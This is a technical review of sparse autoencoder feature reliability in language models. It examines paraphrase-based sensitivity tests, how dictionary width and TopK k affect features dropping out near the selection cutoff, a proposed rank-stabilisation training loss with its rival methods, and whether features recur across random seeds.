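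A table in the paper's appendix has a column labelled average sensitivity, with values of about 0.98 at every width after filtering. The column probably shows how often features fire on their own shortened snippets rather than sensitivity, which falls with width.

A wider SAE can have a lower average sensitivity without having fewer reliable features. About 49% of the features sampled from the 65,000-feature SAEs passed the test's filters, compared with 21% at a million features. If those shares hold for the whole dictionaries, the wider SAE has about seven times as many testable features, and most of them are sensitive. The average can't show whether features the narrow SAE already had became less sensitive or whether the new ones lowered it. Matching features between the two SAEs by decoder direction and scoring the matched ones separately could distinguish these explanations.

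### Well-explained features that miss

In one SAE with a million features, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the matching texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Well-explained features therefore usually have good sensitivity, but across all the features tested, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Most features with high sensitivity and a poor explanation score looked interpretable on inspection, which suggests that errors in the explanation scores partly account for the weak correlation.

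Low sensitivity could also result from badly written test texts. To rule this out, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. The comparison included only features with high explanation scores.

| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the feature failed to fire | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Real text on which the feature fired | 24 | 83% indistinguishable from the examples |
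| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

People could hardly tell the failed texts from genuine examples, which is good evidence that the misses are real. The new texts were also not copies, since about 3% shared a run of five or more tokens with an example, slightly below the rate between pairs of real examples.

Some misses occur because the trigger comes too early in the text. In about 30% of the new texts, the token meant to trigger the feature had at most five tokens before it, and the feature failed to fire more often in these texts. Eight well-explained features never fired on the new texts, and for three of them the likely reason was that the texts began with the trigger. Asking for more text before the trigger would remove this problem. Other misses might occur because a feature depends on a property that annotators didn't notice, but such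 a feature would still be a poor detector for anyone relying on the examples.

### Sensitivity when width and *k* grow together

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs whose width and *k* had both increased fourfold. The table shows averages over five training runs on 10 million tokens.

| | Width 3,072, *k* = 32 | Width 12,288, *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, rare features | 0.650 | 0.585 |
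| Sensitivity, medium features | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Sensitivity, common features | 0.998 | 0.956 |
| Reconstruction error | 1.672 | 0.880 |

Reconstruction error fell by almost half while rare features became less sensitive. The drop in sensitivity is nearly three times its standard error, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it.

The paper describes the loss as selective because common features stayed above 0.95. But medium features lost as much as rare ones, although that estimate is less certain. Common features also have an advantage in this test because a feature that fires on at least half of all inputs will often fire on a paraphrase, whatever the text means.

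Training length affected sensitivity more than the fourfold increase in dictionary size did. Between 200,000 and 10 million training tokens, rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.802 to 0.650 in the narrow SAE and from 0.793 to 0.585 in the wide one. A barely trained SAE can therefore look more reliable than one trained for longer. This makes it harder to compare SAEs of different widths, because a wider SAE needs more tokens to converge, and the extra training may itself lower its sensitivity. Testing both SAEs at several points in training would help separate the effect of width from that of training length.

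Larger dictionaries also had lower rare-feature sensitivity in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, quadrupling both width and *k* lowered it from 0.987 to 0.929. In Gemma-2-9B, quadrupling the width with *k* fixed at 64 lowered it from 0.672 to 0.647.

When Huang and colleagues varied width and *k* separately on GPT-2, most of the loss came from the larger *k*. This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rises with L0. But the two studies tested different models and features, and the paraphrase test changes more of the wording than the other test does. Running both tests on the same SAEs would show whether the results really conflict.

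### Features left out of the averages

Both tests exclude most of the features in a wide SAE. In the test with newly written texts, the filters removed 51% of sampled features at width 65,000 and 79% at a million. Many of the excluded features did not fire on shortened versions of their own snippets, so they may depend on longer contexts.

The decline with width persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cutoff, but whatever the cutoff, the scores of the excluded features are unknown. At a million features, the 21% they tested averaged about 0.86. The average over all features could therefore be anywhere from 0.18, if the excluded features never fired again, to 0.97, if they always did. Longer snippets would let researchers test more of the excluded features, and a larger sample of text would include more of the rare ones.

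The 0.5% cutoff has a similar effect in the paraphrase test. The 12,288-feature GPT-2 SAE has 11,892 alive features, of which 2,599 are rare, 511 medium and 24 common. The other 8,758, almost three-quarters of the alive features, fall below the cutoff. The label "rare" does not include them, although people widen dictionaries largely to gain features like these.

The result for rare features depends on even fewer cases. Huang and colleagues report an average of 918 cases across 148 pairs in which a rare feature was active on a source text. That is about six per pair, although up to 128 features can be active on each text.

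They also report that an average of 131 rare features were active on a source text, which is impossible when *k* is 128. The figure may instead be the number of different rare features active on at least one source text. If so, each feature would account for about seven cases, and the result would describe only 5% of the SAE's rare features.

### Features that track wording

Huang and colleagues treat sensitivity as a measure of reliability, but they don't claim that every failure to fire is an error, because a feature may rightly track a particular word.

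The misses are more serious when people believe a feature tracks meaning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning. Some stopped firing on paraphrases that kept the reasoning and could fire on texts without any. They may have been responding to words that often accompany reasoning.

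Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. They selected a backtracking feature from each SAE, then removed cue words such as "wait" from new test passages while keeping the change of plan. The features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5% of these passages. A feature from an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected 66%, so the language model's activations contained information about backtracking that the other features missed.

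Newly written similar texts are an easier test for features of this kind. The prompt shows GPT-4.1-mini the marked tokens and instructs it to preserve whatever the examples share, so it will probably keep the word "wait" if they all contain it. Running both tests on the same features is more informative than running only one. A feature that scores well on similar texts but badly on paraphrases probably tracks wording. If it scores badly on both, it is unreliable even for its apparent trigger.

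*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the features active in Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences with those active on paraphrases and translations of the same sentences. It measured overlap as the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. The overlap averaged 0.63 for English paraphrases, which means that about 77% of the features stay active if both texts have the same number of active features.

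The overlap was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in the two languages. Some features therefore follow meaning across languages, but not equally well. Features whose automatic labels described content missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in English. This difference was not apparent from the labels, so anyone using a feature as a detector in another language should test it in that language.

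A new text can also contain extra content, which affects the result even when the original concept is still present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to nouns, such as "yellow" before "shovel", and compared the features active on the noun with and without the adjective. Many of the original features switched off. A TopK SAE that already has *k* active features cannot activate one for "yellow" without dropping another. Test texts should therefore contain about as much information as the originals, and asking for a similar length only partly ensures this.

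### Averaging activations over a text

The GPT-2 SAEs in the paraphrase test learned from the activations of single tokens, but Huang and colleagues tested them on averages over whole texts. This can change which features are active. Before selection, a feature's score is a linear function of the activation, so its score on the average is the average of its scores on the tokens. Suppose a feature scores 5 on one token of a text and −1 on the other 19. It may fire strongly on that token, but its score on the average is −0.7, so it is inactive there. A feature with a modest positive score on every token can be active on the average even if it never ranks high enough to fire on any token.

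The test therefore favours features that respond to a text as a whole over those that respond to a single word. This may explain why so few rare features were included in the average. The comparison is harder to interpret because the frequency bands are based on single-token activations, while the sensitivity scores are based on averaged activations.

A control in the same paper suggests that the mismatch matters. Huang and colleagues checked how often rare features active on a source text were also active on a paraphrase of a different text. They were active in 45% of cases, compared with 69% for a paraphrase of the source text. A feature that fires on at most 5% of single-token activations would not normally be active on 45% of unrelated texts, so many of the measured features probably respond to averaged activations in general. Only the 24-percentage-point difference clearly reflects the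 text's content.

Encoding each token separately avoids this problem. Turner and colleagues counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in a snippet, while Wang and colleagues averaged the codes after encoding for their token-level SAEs. Karne used only the last token of each sentence, because averaging over tokens did not separate related texts from unrelated ones as cleanly. With any of these rules, the score should be compared with scores for unrelated texts, because longer texts give a feature more chances to fire.

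### Comparing scores from different texts

Sensitivity depends heavily on the test texts. The same five SAEs with 12,288 features had a rare-feature sensitivity of 0.585 on the validation collection and 0.467 on the held-out one. This 12-point difference is almost twice the loss from increasing width and *k* together. A score from one paper therefore can't serve as a standard for an SAE tested on other texts.

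Even within the paper, some scores for this SAE don't match. The main result is 0.585, but an appendix table comparing training methods gives 0.454 for what appears to be the same baseline, with identical reconstruction error and alive coverage. The table's caption describes the same paraphrase procedure as the main results. The table may use different texts, since 0.454 is close to the held-out score, but the paper does not explain the difference. The 69% in the control with unrelated paraphrases is also well above the main result, although both figures describe how often rare features stay active.

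These discrepancies make the absolute values uncertain, but comparisons within one table are still valid because the SAEs share the same texts and procedure. The reported error bars don't cover this uncertainty because they only measure variation between training runs. The 148 validation pairs come from about 75 source texts, and a different set of texts could give a different drop between the two widths. One can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the source texts many times, keeping all paraphrases of a text together, and recalculating the difference between the SAEs each time.

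## Why features drop out near the selection cutoff, and attempts to prevent it

A feature switches off when its score falls below the selection cutoff, even if the score has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why rare features became less sensitive in their larger GPT-2 SAEs. They attribute the loss to the active budget *k* and find almost no effect of width. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width and rises with L0, so the two papers disagree about the effect of width.

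### Varying width and *k* separately

Huang and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small for each combination of three widths and three values of *k*. They kept the training tokens, settings and paraphrase test the same. Each figure below is the average sensitivity of rare features (those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) at one width across all three values of *k*, or at one value of *k* across all three widths.

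| Factor | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while sensitivity differed by at most 1.9 points across the three widths. Reconstruction error fell as *k* grew, from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest width.

Chance differences between training runs can't explain the effect of *k*. In the main GPT-2 comparison, sensitivity varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If it varied as much here, the difference between two averages of nine SAEs would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. The effect of *k* is eight times that. But the experiment could easily have missed a width effect of three points.

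The paper reports only these averages, not the nine individual results, and they fit poorly with its main comparison, where SAEs with width 12,288 and *k* = 128 scored 0.585. For that width to average 0.570, the SAEs with smaller *k* would have to average about 0.56, so sensitivity would not fall as *k* increased. If the *k* = 128 score were instead 0.454, the lower figure in the paper's appendix, the others would average 0.63 and sensitivity would fall. The experiment may therefore have used the scoring that produced the lower figure, and the nine individual results would show whether it did.

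### How a small margin leads to a dropped feature

Write *aᵢ(z)* for the score of feature *i* on activation *z*, and *cᵢ(z)* for the cutoff it must exceed. Its active margin is

mᵢ(z) = aᵢ(z) − cᵢ(z)

In a TopK SAE, the cutoff is the *k*th largest score among the other features, or zero if that score is negative. A paraphrase produces a new activation *z′* and shifts the margin by

ηᵢ = mᵢ(z′) − mᵢ(z)

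The feature drops out exactly when its new margin is negative, meaning ηᵢ is below −mᵢ(z). This shift, ηᵢ, can be negative because the feature's own score falls, the cutoff rises, or both.

If F is the cumulative distribution of the shift over all paraphrases of a text, then

P(drop) = F(−mᵢ(z))

This holds whatever the distribution's shape. It predicts more drops at smaller margins as long as paraphrases shift the margins of different features in similar ways. If the shift also follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

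P(drop) = Φ((−mᵢ(z) − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a feature has a margin of 0.5, and ten paraphrases shift it by −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Four of the shifts are below −0.5, so the drop rate is 40%. The shifts have a mean of −0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.87. With these values, the normal formula gives Φ(−0.14), or about 45%. With a margin of 2, one paraphrase in ten would still remove the feature, but the formula gives only 3%. The formula underestimates drops at large margins when a few paraphrases cause unusually big shifts.

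The mean shift will usually be negative because the test starts from texts on which the feature is active. Some of those scores are high partly by chance, so scores on the paraphrases tend to be lower.

### Measured drop rates

Huang and colleagues used SAEs with width 12,288 and *k* = 128, and sorted the features selected on their source texts into eight equal groups by margin. The drop rate fell with each group farther from the cutoff, from 94.1% in the nearest to 0.6% in the farthest.

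They also summarise the relationship with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen feature that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that stayed active. A value of 0.5 means the margin is useless as a predictor, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

| GPT-2 layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.728 |
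| 9 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.760 |
| 11 | 0.747 |

The margin is therefore a useful predictor at every layer tested, though the layer 8 value comes from one training run and the others from two.

The 94.1% figure is probably too high. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs in the full collection. They must therefore include nearly every feature that the SAE selected, even those with negative scores, which the ReLU sets to zero. The count may treat these features as dropped even though they were never active. The drop rates in the eight groups also imply an AUROC of about 0.90, far above the 0.728 reported for the same layer, so the two results very likely describe different cases.

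A check on a JumpReLU SAE avoids this problem, because every feature above its learned threshold is active. Huang and colleagues used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and recorded 9,174 cases in which a feature was active on a source text. The table compares the drop rates in these cases with those predicted by the normal formula. The formula uses each group's average shift and the same standard deviation, 1.13, for every group, chosen to match the first row.

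| Average margin on source | Average shift | Predicted drop rate | Observed drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.43 | 62% (fitted) | 61.8% |
| 0.37 | −0.38 | 51% | 48.5% |
| 0.94 | −0.39 | 32% | 28.6% |
| 2.13 | −0.45 | 7% | 11.3% |
| 4.70 | −0.74 | under 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 16.46 | −0.97 | 0% | 1.5% |

The average shift is negative in every group. The formula predicts drops well at small margins, but at large margins features drop more often than it predicts, as in the example with ten paraphrases. These groups imply an AUROC of about 0.80, similar to the GPT-2 values.

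*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) provides independent evidence from a different kind of disturbance. Li set one active feature to zero in small Pythia language models and recorded which features a TopK SAE selected at the next layer. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs of public SAEs. These SAEs had a *k* of only 16 or 32, so a small *k* doesn't prevent such changes.

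Li also tried to predict which features would enter the selection. On one pair, picking the unselected features nearest the cutoff was right 43% of the time. Also using the predicted change in each feature's score raised this to 85%. A feature near the cutoff can therefore cross it, but whether it does depends largely on how the disturbance affects its score.

### Outranked features and zeroed scores

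A feature can drop out of a TopK SAE because competitors outrank it or because its score is no longer positive. Huang and colleagues say they report these two causes separately, but their paper gives no breakdown.

The difference matters because rank has no effect on which features are active when the *k*th largest score is negative. Every feature with a positive score is then active, and a slightly larger or smaller *k* would change nothing. The *k*th score is often negative when *k* is large, and averaging activations over a whole text, as the paraphrase test does, probably makes this more common. Many of the drops at *k* = 128 may therefore not be caused by ranking.

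In one of the paper's examples, a sentence describes the group BIGBANG as transcending language, and the paraphrase has it surpassing language barriers. A rare feature falls from rank 128 to rank 155 and is no longer selected. But according to an appendix, the source scores in such examples are often zero or negative, so the feature may not have been active in the first place.

Researchers can count the two kinds of drop with little extra work by recording the paraphrase score of each feature that was active on the source but not on the paraphrase. If the score is zero or negative, the ReLU would have switched the feature off at any *k*. If it is positive, other features outranked it.

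For outranked features, it also helps to compare how far the feature's score fell with how far the cutoff rose. Huang and colleagues' margin results don't establish their claim that a paraphrase can remove a feature without erasing the meaning behind it, just by letting competitors overtake it. All the active features on one text have the same cutoff, so ranking them by margin is the same as ranking them by score. The results therefore also fit the simpler explanation that weakly active features drop more often because the text contained little of what they respond to. The JumpReLU SAE supports this explanation, since its features don't compete for places but still drop in the same pattern.

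Bolik and colleagues provide some further evidence for fading scores. When they added an adjective to a noun, typically 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun alone switched off. Among the lost features that had been active at earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. These features seem to have faded from the activation without being actively suppressed. They caution that the result may not carry over to paraphrases.

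The two kinds of drop also differ in how much they change the code. A feature that falls below a positive cutoff goes from a substantial value to zero, while one whose score falls below zero was already contributing almost nothing. In Li's TopK SAEs, features that entered or left the selection made up 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. In a ReLU SAE they made up only 5%, although at least one feature crossed zero in 69% of cases. Sensitivity counts either kind of drop as one miss, so reporting how much of the features' total activation remains is also useful.

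### Crowding at the cutoff

Huang and colleagues also propose using the share of texts on which the *k*th and (*k* + 1)th scores differ by less than 0.01 as a warning sign for a whole SAE. In the experiment with nine combinations, this share rose from 10% to 27% to 54% as *k* grew, and it barely changed with width. This matches the pattern for sensitivity, and it is their main reason for thinking that features drop out because scores are crowded near the cutoff.

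The match breaks down when *k* stays the same. At width 12,288 and *k* = 128, longer training reduced the crowding, but sensitivity fell.

| Training tokens | Texts with a gap below 0.01 | Rare-feature sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 66.5% | 0.793 |
| 1 million | 61.8% | 0.748 |
| 10 million | 54.0% | 0.585 |

In a separate check, the cutoff was less crowded at layer 10 than at layer 8 (43.8% against 55.4%), but sensitivity was also lower (0.721 against 0.793).

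A gap of 0.01 is probably too small to matter. When GPT-2 features were grouped by margin, those with margins of around 1 dropped out almost half the time, so paraphrases must often shift margins by about that much. With shifts that large, it makes little difference whether the nearest competitor is 0.005 or 0.05 away.

Tiny gaps at the cutoff also occur in ordinary trained SAEs. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a median gap of 0.0001 in a TopK SAE with *k* = 256. When they trained versions with random noise added to the scores before selection, two passes over the same token selected sets of features that overlapped only slightly more than random sets would. But this noise was 80 to 540 times the gap and severely damaged reconstruction, so the result shows the effect of a very large disturbance, not of a paraphrase. The margins of individual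 features are a better guide than the gap.

### Different features in the rare band

Another weakness of the experiment as evidence about *k* is that a larger *k* makes features fire more often, but the definition of a rare feature stays the same. At width 12,288, the average feature's firing rate could be below the rare band with *k* = 32 and inside it with *k* = 128.

Suppose a feature fires on 0.3% of inputs at *k* = 32 and on 0.9% at *k* = 128, which puts it in the rare band only at the larger *k*. If its scores are unchanged, two-thirds of its activations at *k* = 128 ranked too low to be selected at *k* = 32. A feature that goes from 3% to 6% rises above the band. The average reliability of rare features could fall because weakly active features have joined the group, even if no individual feature has become less reliable.

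Widening the dictionary at a fixed *k* has the opposite effect on frequencies, so the same problem could hide a real loss from width. To rule this out, researchers could track the same features across SAEs by matching their decoder directions. They could also weight features so that every SAE has the same frequency distribution, as Tian and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues report neither check.

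### The disagreement over width and *k*

The two papers differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | Huang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main SAEs | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Language model | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
| Width | 3,072 to 12,288 | About 65,000 to 1 million |
| Active features | *k* of 32 to 128 | L0 of 20 to 200 |
| Features tested | Active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs | At least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and active on 90% of their own snippets |
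| Source texts | All test texts on which the feature is active | 15 snippets, mostly those with the strongest activations |
| New texts | Paraphrases, averaged over tokens | Newly written snippets, encoded token by token |

The studies conflict less over width. Tian and colleagues found a loss of about seven points over a sixteenfold increase in width, or three to four points for each fourfold increase. The GPT-2 experiment tested only one fourfold increase and could have missed a loss of three to four points. Huang and colleagues' Gemma SAEs, which kept *k* fixed, lost 2.5 points when width quadrupled. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that increasing width causes a modest loss.

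The two papers conflict over the number of active features, and the type of SAE might explain this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as L0 rises, the cutoff falls in BatchTopK SAEs, while the thresholds in JumpReLU SAEs rise and vary more. They suggest that JumpReLU SAEs cope better with a high L0 because each feature can adjust its own threshold. But SAE type alone is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Tian and colleagues also saw sensitivity generally rise with L0 in a second set of seven SAE types, which included TopK. The results from that second set were noisy.

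The choice of source texts may matter more. A lower cutoff makes it easier for a feature to fire on a new text and also adds weak activations to the source texts. The table shows both effects for a hypothetical feature whose scores stay the same while the cutoff falls from 2 to 1.

| Score on source | Score on paraphrase | Result with cutoff 2 | Result with cutoff 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 5.0 | Stays active | Stays active |
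| 3.0 | 1.8 | Drops | Stays active |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | Not active on source | Drops |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | Not active on source | Drops |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | Not active on source | Drops |
| Sensitivity, all active sources | | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Sensitivity, two strongest sources | | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Sensitivity falls if the test uses every text that activates the feature, as Huang and colleagues do, and rises if it uses only the texts that activate it most strongly, as Tian and colleagues mostly do. Both findings could therefore be correct, and a larger *k* would not be a problem for someone who ignores weak activations.

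A first test of this explanation could take existing SAEs with *k* = 128 and recalculate sensitivity using only the features that ranked in the top 32 on each source text. If the result is at least as high as for the SAEs trained with *k* = 32, the added weak activations account for the loss. If it is still lower, the larger *k* has made even the strongly active features less reliable.

A decisive experiment would train TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on one language model at several widths, with several L0 values at each width. It would then run both sensitivity tests on matched features, encoding each token separately, and report results for strong and weak source activations separately.

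### Pairwise rank stabilisation

Huang and colleagues propose a change to training that keeps a source text's active features above their competitors on the paraphrase. It adds this term to the loss:

L_rank = λ × average over *i* in S(x) of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

B(x′) = τ × (ln Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(x′)/τ) − ln R)

Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the usual reconstruction loss on activations from single tokens.
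2. Take a source text *x* and its paraphrase *x′*, each represented by its average activation, and list the features active on the source. This list is S(x).
3. On the paraphrase, find the *R* features ranked just below the cutoff, from *k* + 1 to *k* + *R*. The sum in B(x′) runs over these competitors.
4. Combine their scores into the single number B(x′), which lies between their average and their maximum. The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how close it is to the maximum.
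5. Compare the paraphrase score of each feature in S(x) with B(x′). A feature that is ahead by at least γ = 0.01 adds nothing to the loss, and any other feature adds the amount by which it falls short.
6. Average these amounts, multiply by the weight λ and add the result to the reconstruction loss. Then update the SAE.

For example, with *R* = 2 and competitors scoring 0.5 and 0.3, B is about 0.405. A source feature that scores 1.0 on the paraphrase adds nothing, while one that scores 0.2 adds 0.01 + 0.205 = 0.215, so training raises its score on the paraphrase and lowers the competitors' scores.

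The loss doesn't guarantee that a feature stays active. If the competitor scoring 0.5 in this example was active on the source, it would add nothing to the loss, even though it ranks just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. If the cutoff is negative, a feature can also score higher than its competitors and still have a negative score, which the ReLU sets to zero.

Nor does the loss penalise a feature for firing on unrelated text. A feature that fired on everything would satisfy it perfectly.

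### Rival training methods

Huang and colleagues compared their method with seven others at width 12,288 and *k* = 128, using five training runs for each.

| Method | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Alive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Pairwise rank stabilisation | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
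| LSE boundary | 0.586 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Hinge boundary | 0.580 | 0.889 | 96.6% |
| Rare-band margin | 0.562 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
| Contrastive alignment | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Margin plus paraphrase consistency | 0.432 | 3.566 | 73.4% |
| Global margin | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |

The global margin penalty is meant to widen the gap at the cutoff on every text. It cut the share of texts with a gap below 0.01 from 54.0% to 26.8%, but sensitivity fell by almost 16 points and reconstruction error quadrupled, exceeding the 2.786 of a much smaller SAE with 768 features and *k* = 16. Because the penalty did so much other damage, this isn't a clean test of whether a wider gap would help, but it does show that training for a wider gap is a bad way to get reliable features.

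The hinge boundary method uses a similar penalty on the same gap, but it barely changed the crowding or the sensitivity. The paper doesn't explain why the two methods' results differed so much. The LSE boundary method replaces the nearest competitor with the combined score B, and the rare-band method applies its penalty only to rare features. Neither improved sensitivity, although the rare-band SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error.

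The two successful methods, rank stabilisation and paraphrase consistency, both compare the source with its paraphrase. Paraphrase consistency rewards the SAE for activating the same features on both texts, without treating features near the cutoff differently. It gained 7.1 points, more than half of rank stabilisation's 12.3. But comparing paired texts isn't enough by itself, because contrastive alignment, which pulls the activations of paired texts together, lowered sensitivity by 8 points.

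The comparison probably favours rank stabilisation. Huang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of λ and *R* on the validation texts and reported the best one (λ = 0.004, *R* = 8) in the table, but they describe no similar search for the other methods. All 16 combinations improved on ordinary training, but with the smallest λ the gain was only about five points, which is less than the gain from paraphrase consistency.

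### Held-out texts and other models

The held-out pairs give the fairest estimate of the gain because they weren't used to choose the settings. On these pairs, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with reconstruction error and alive coverage almost unchanged. Rare features still dropped out on about 44% of paraphrases. Huang and colleagues didn't test the rival methods on these texts.

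Results on other models were weaker. Both checks used three training runs and the validation texts.

| Model | Width and *k* | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24,576, *k* = 128 | 0.929 | 0.946 | +1.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65,536, *k* = 64 | 0.647 | 0.639 | −0.8 points |

The gain on Qwen is about twice its standard error. It is small partly because there was little left to improve, but it still removed about a quarter of the misses. The change on Gemma is within the variation between runs, even though features there had more room to improve, missing over a third of the paraphrases. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method can do less for Gemma because its cutoff is less crowded. This is only one possibility, since crowding predicts sensitivity poorly elsewhere. Features on Gemma might also drop out mainly because their scores fall, which a ranking loss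 doesn't directly address.

A more serious doubt is that most of the GPT-2 gain seems to come from features firing more readily on any text, though the estimates are noisy. In the control with unrelated paraphrases, rank stabilisation raised the share of rare features active on the correct paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share active on an unrelated one from 45.2% to 50.7%. The difference between the two grew by only one percentage point, from 23.8 to 24.8. Further tests of the method should measure firing on unrelated texts as well as sensitivity.

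No one appears to have independently replicated the effect of *k* or the benefit of rank stabilisation yet. Li's experiments confirm that small disturbances change a TopK selection, but don't test paraphrases or compare different values of *k* at the same width.

Someone who needs a single feature as a detector may not have to retrain the SAE. The encoder computes the feature's score before selection, so they can read that score directly and use labelled examples to choose a threshold. Higher scores on other features then can't exclude it, although its own score can still fall when the wording of the input changes.

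## Testing whether features recur when training is repeated

An SAE starts training from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that they shared 30% of their features. Anyone who labels a feature or builds a detector on it needs to know whether another training run would have found it too.

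### Matching features across runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE has nothing to do with feature 12 in another. The test has to match features before it can compare them:

1. Train several SAEs with the same data, width, *k* and training length but different random seeds.
2. Choose one SAE as the anchor. Compute the cosine similarity between each of its decoder directions and every decoder direction in a second SAE.
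3. Match the features. One option is to take the closest direction for each anchor feature (best match). The other is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Count an anchor feature as recurring if its match has a similarity of at least 0.7.
5. Repeat for the other SAEs. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of them in which it recurs.

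The reappearance rate estimates seed stability. Suppose an anchor SAE has four features and someone retrains it four times. The table shows the similarity of each feature's best match in each retrained SAE.

| Anchor feature | Retrained SAE 1 | Retrained SAE 2 | Retrained SAE 3 | Retrained SAE 4 | Reappearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 75% |
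| 3 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0% |

The average rate is 50%, so a retrained SAE contains half of the anchor's features on average. Rates based on four SAEs are rough, since a feature with a true seed stability of 0.7 has a 24% chance of recurring in all four. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), so the standard error of each rate is about 0.05 or less.

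The two ways of matching can disagree when two anchor features resemble the same feature in the other SAE. Suppose features 1 and 2 have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature A, and 0.2 and 0.3 with feature B. Best match counts both as recurring because both match A. One-to-one matching pairs 1 with A and 2 with B, so only feature 1 counts as recurring, because the similarity between 2 and B is too low. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods on real SAEs and found that the choice hardly mattered, since the resulting sets of matched features were 98% the same.

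The threshold of 0.7 is a convention, but features are very unlikely to reach it by chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair of features then reached 0.7. A stricter threshold lowers the share of features that count as recurring, so results at different thresholds aren't comparable.

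In most of these studies, every SAE also receives the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes features easier to match, so a test that also shuffles the data would be stricter. Public SAEs may be unsuitable for the test because they can share a seed. For example, Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

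### A single score for the whole dictionary

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent an SAE's features are across runs. They propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of *n* features with decoder directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the maximum over one-to-one pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))|

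In the example with features A and B, the better pairing has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, so PW-MCC is 0.6. The score needs no threshold, but it doesn't give the share of features that recur. A score of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a fairly close counterpart, or that most have a near-perfect one and the rest have none.

TopK SAEs trained on 500 million tokens reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and *k* = 20, and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and *k* = 80. Song and colleagues tried values of *k* from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, which on Pythia was the smallest they tried. These scores are therefore best cases rather than typical results.

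The average also hides large differences between rare and common features. On Pythia, features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts. The average was 0.84 for those that fired between 54 and 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the most common ones. At a fixed *k*, a wider dictionary has rarer features, so comparing features within the same frequency band helps separate the effect of width from that of frequency.

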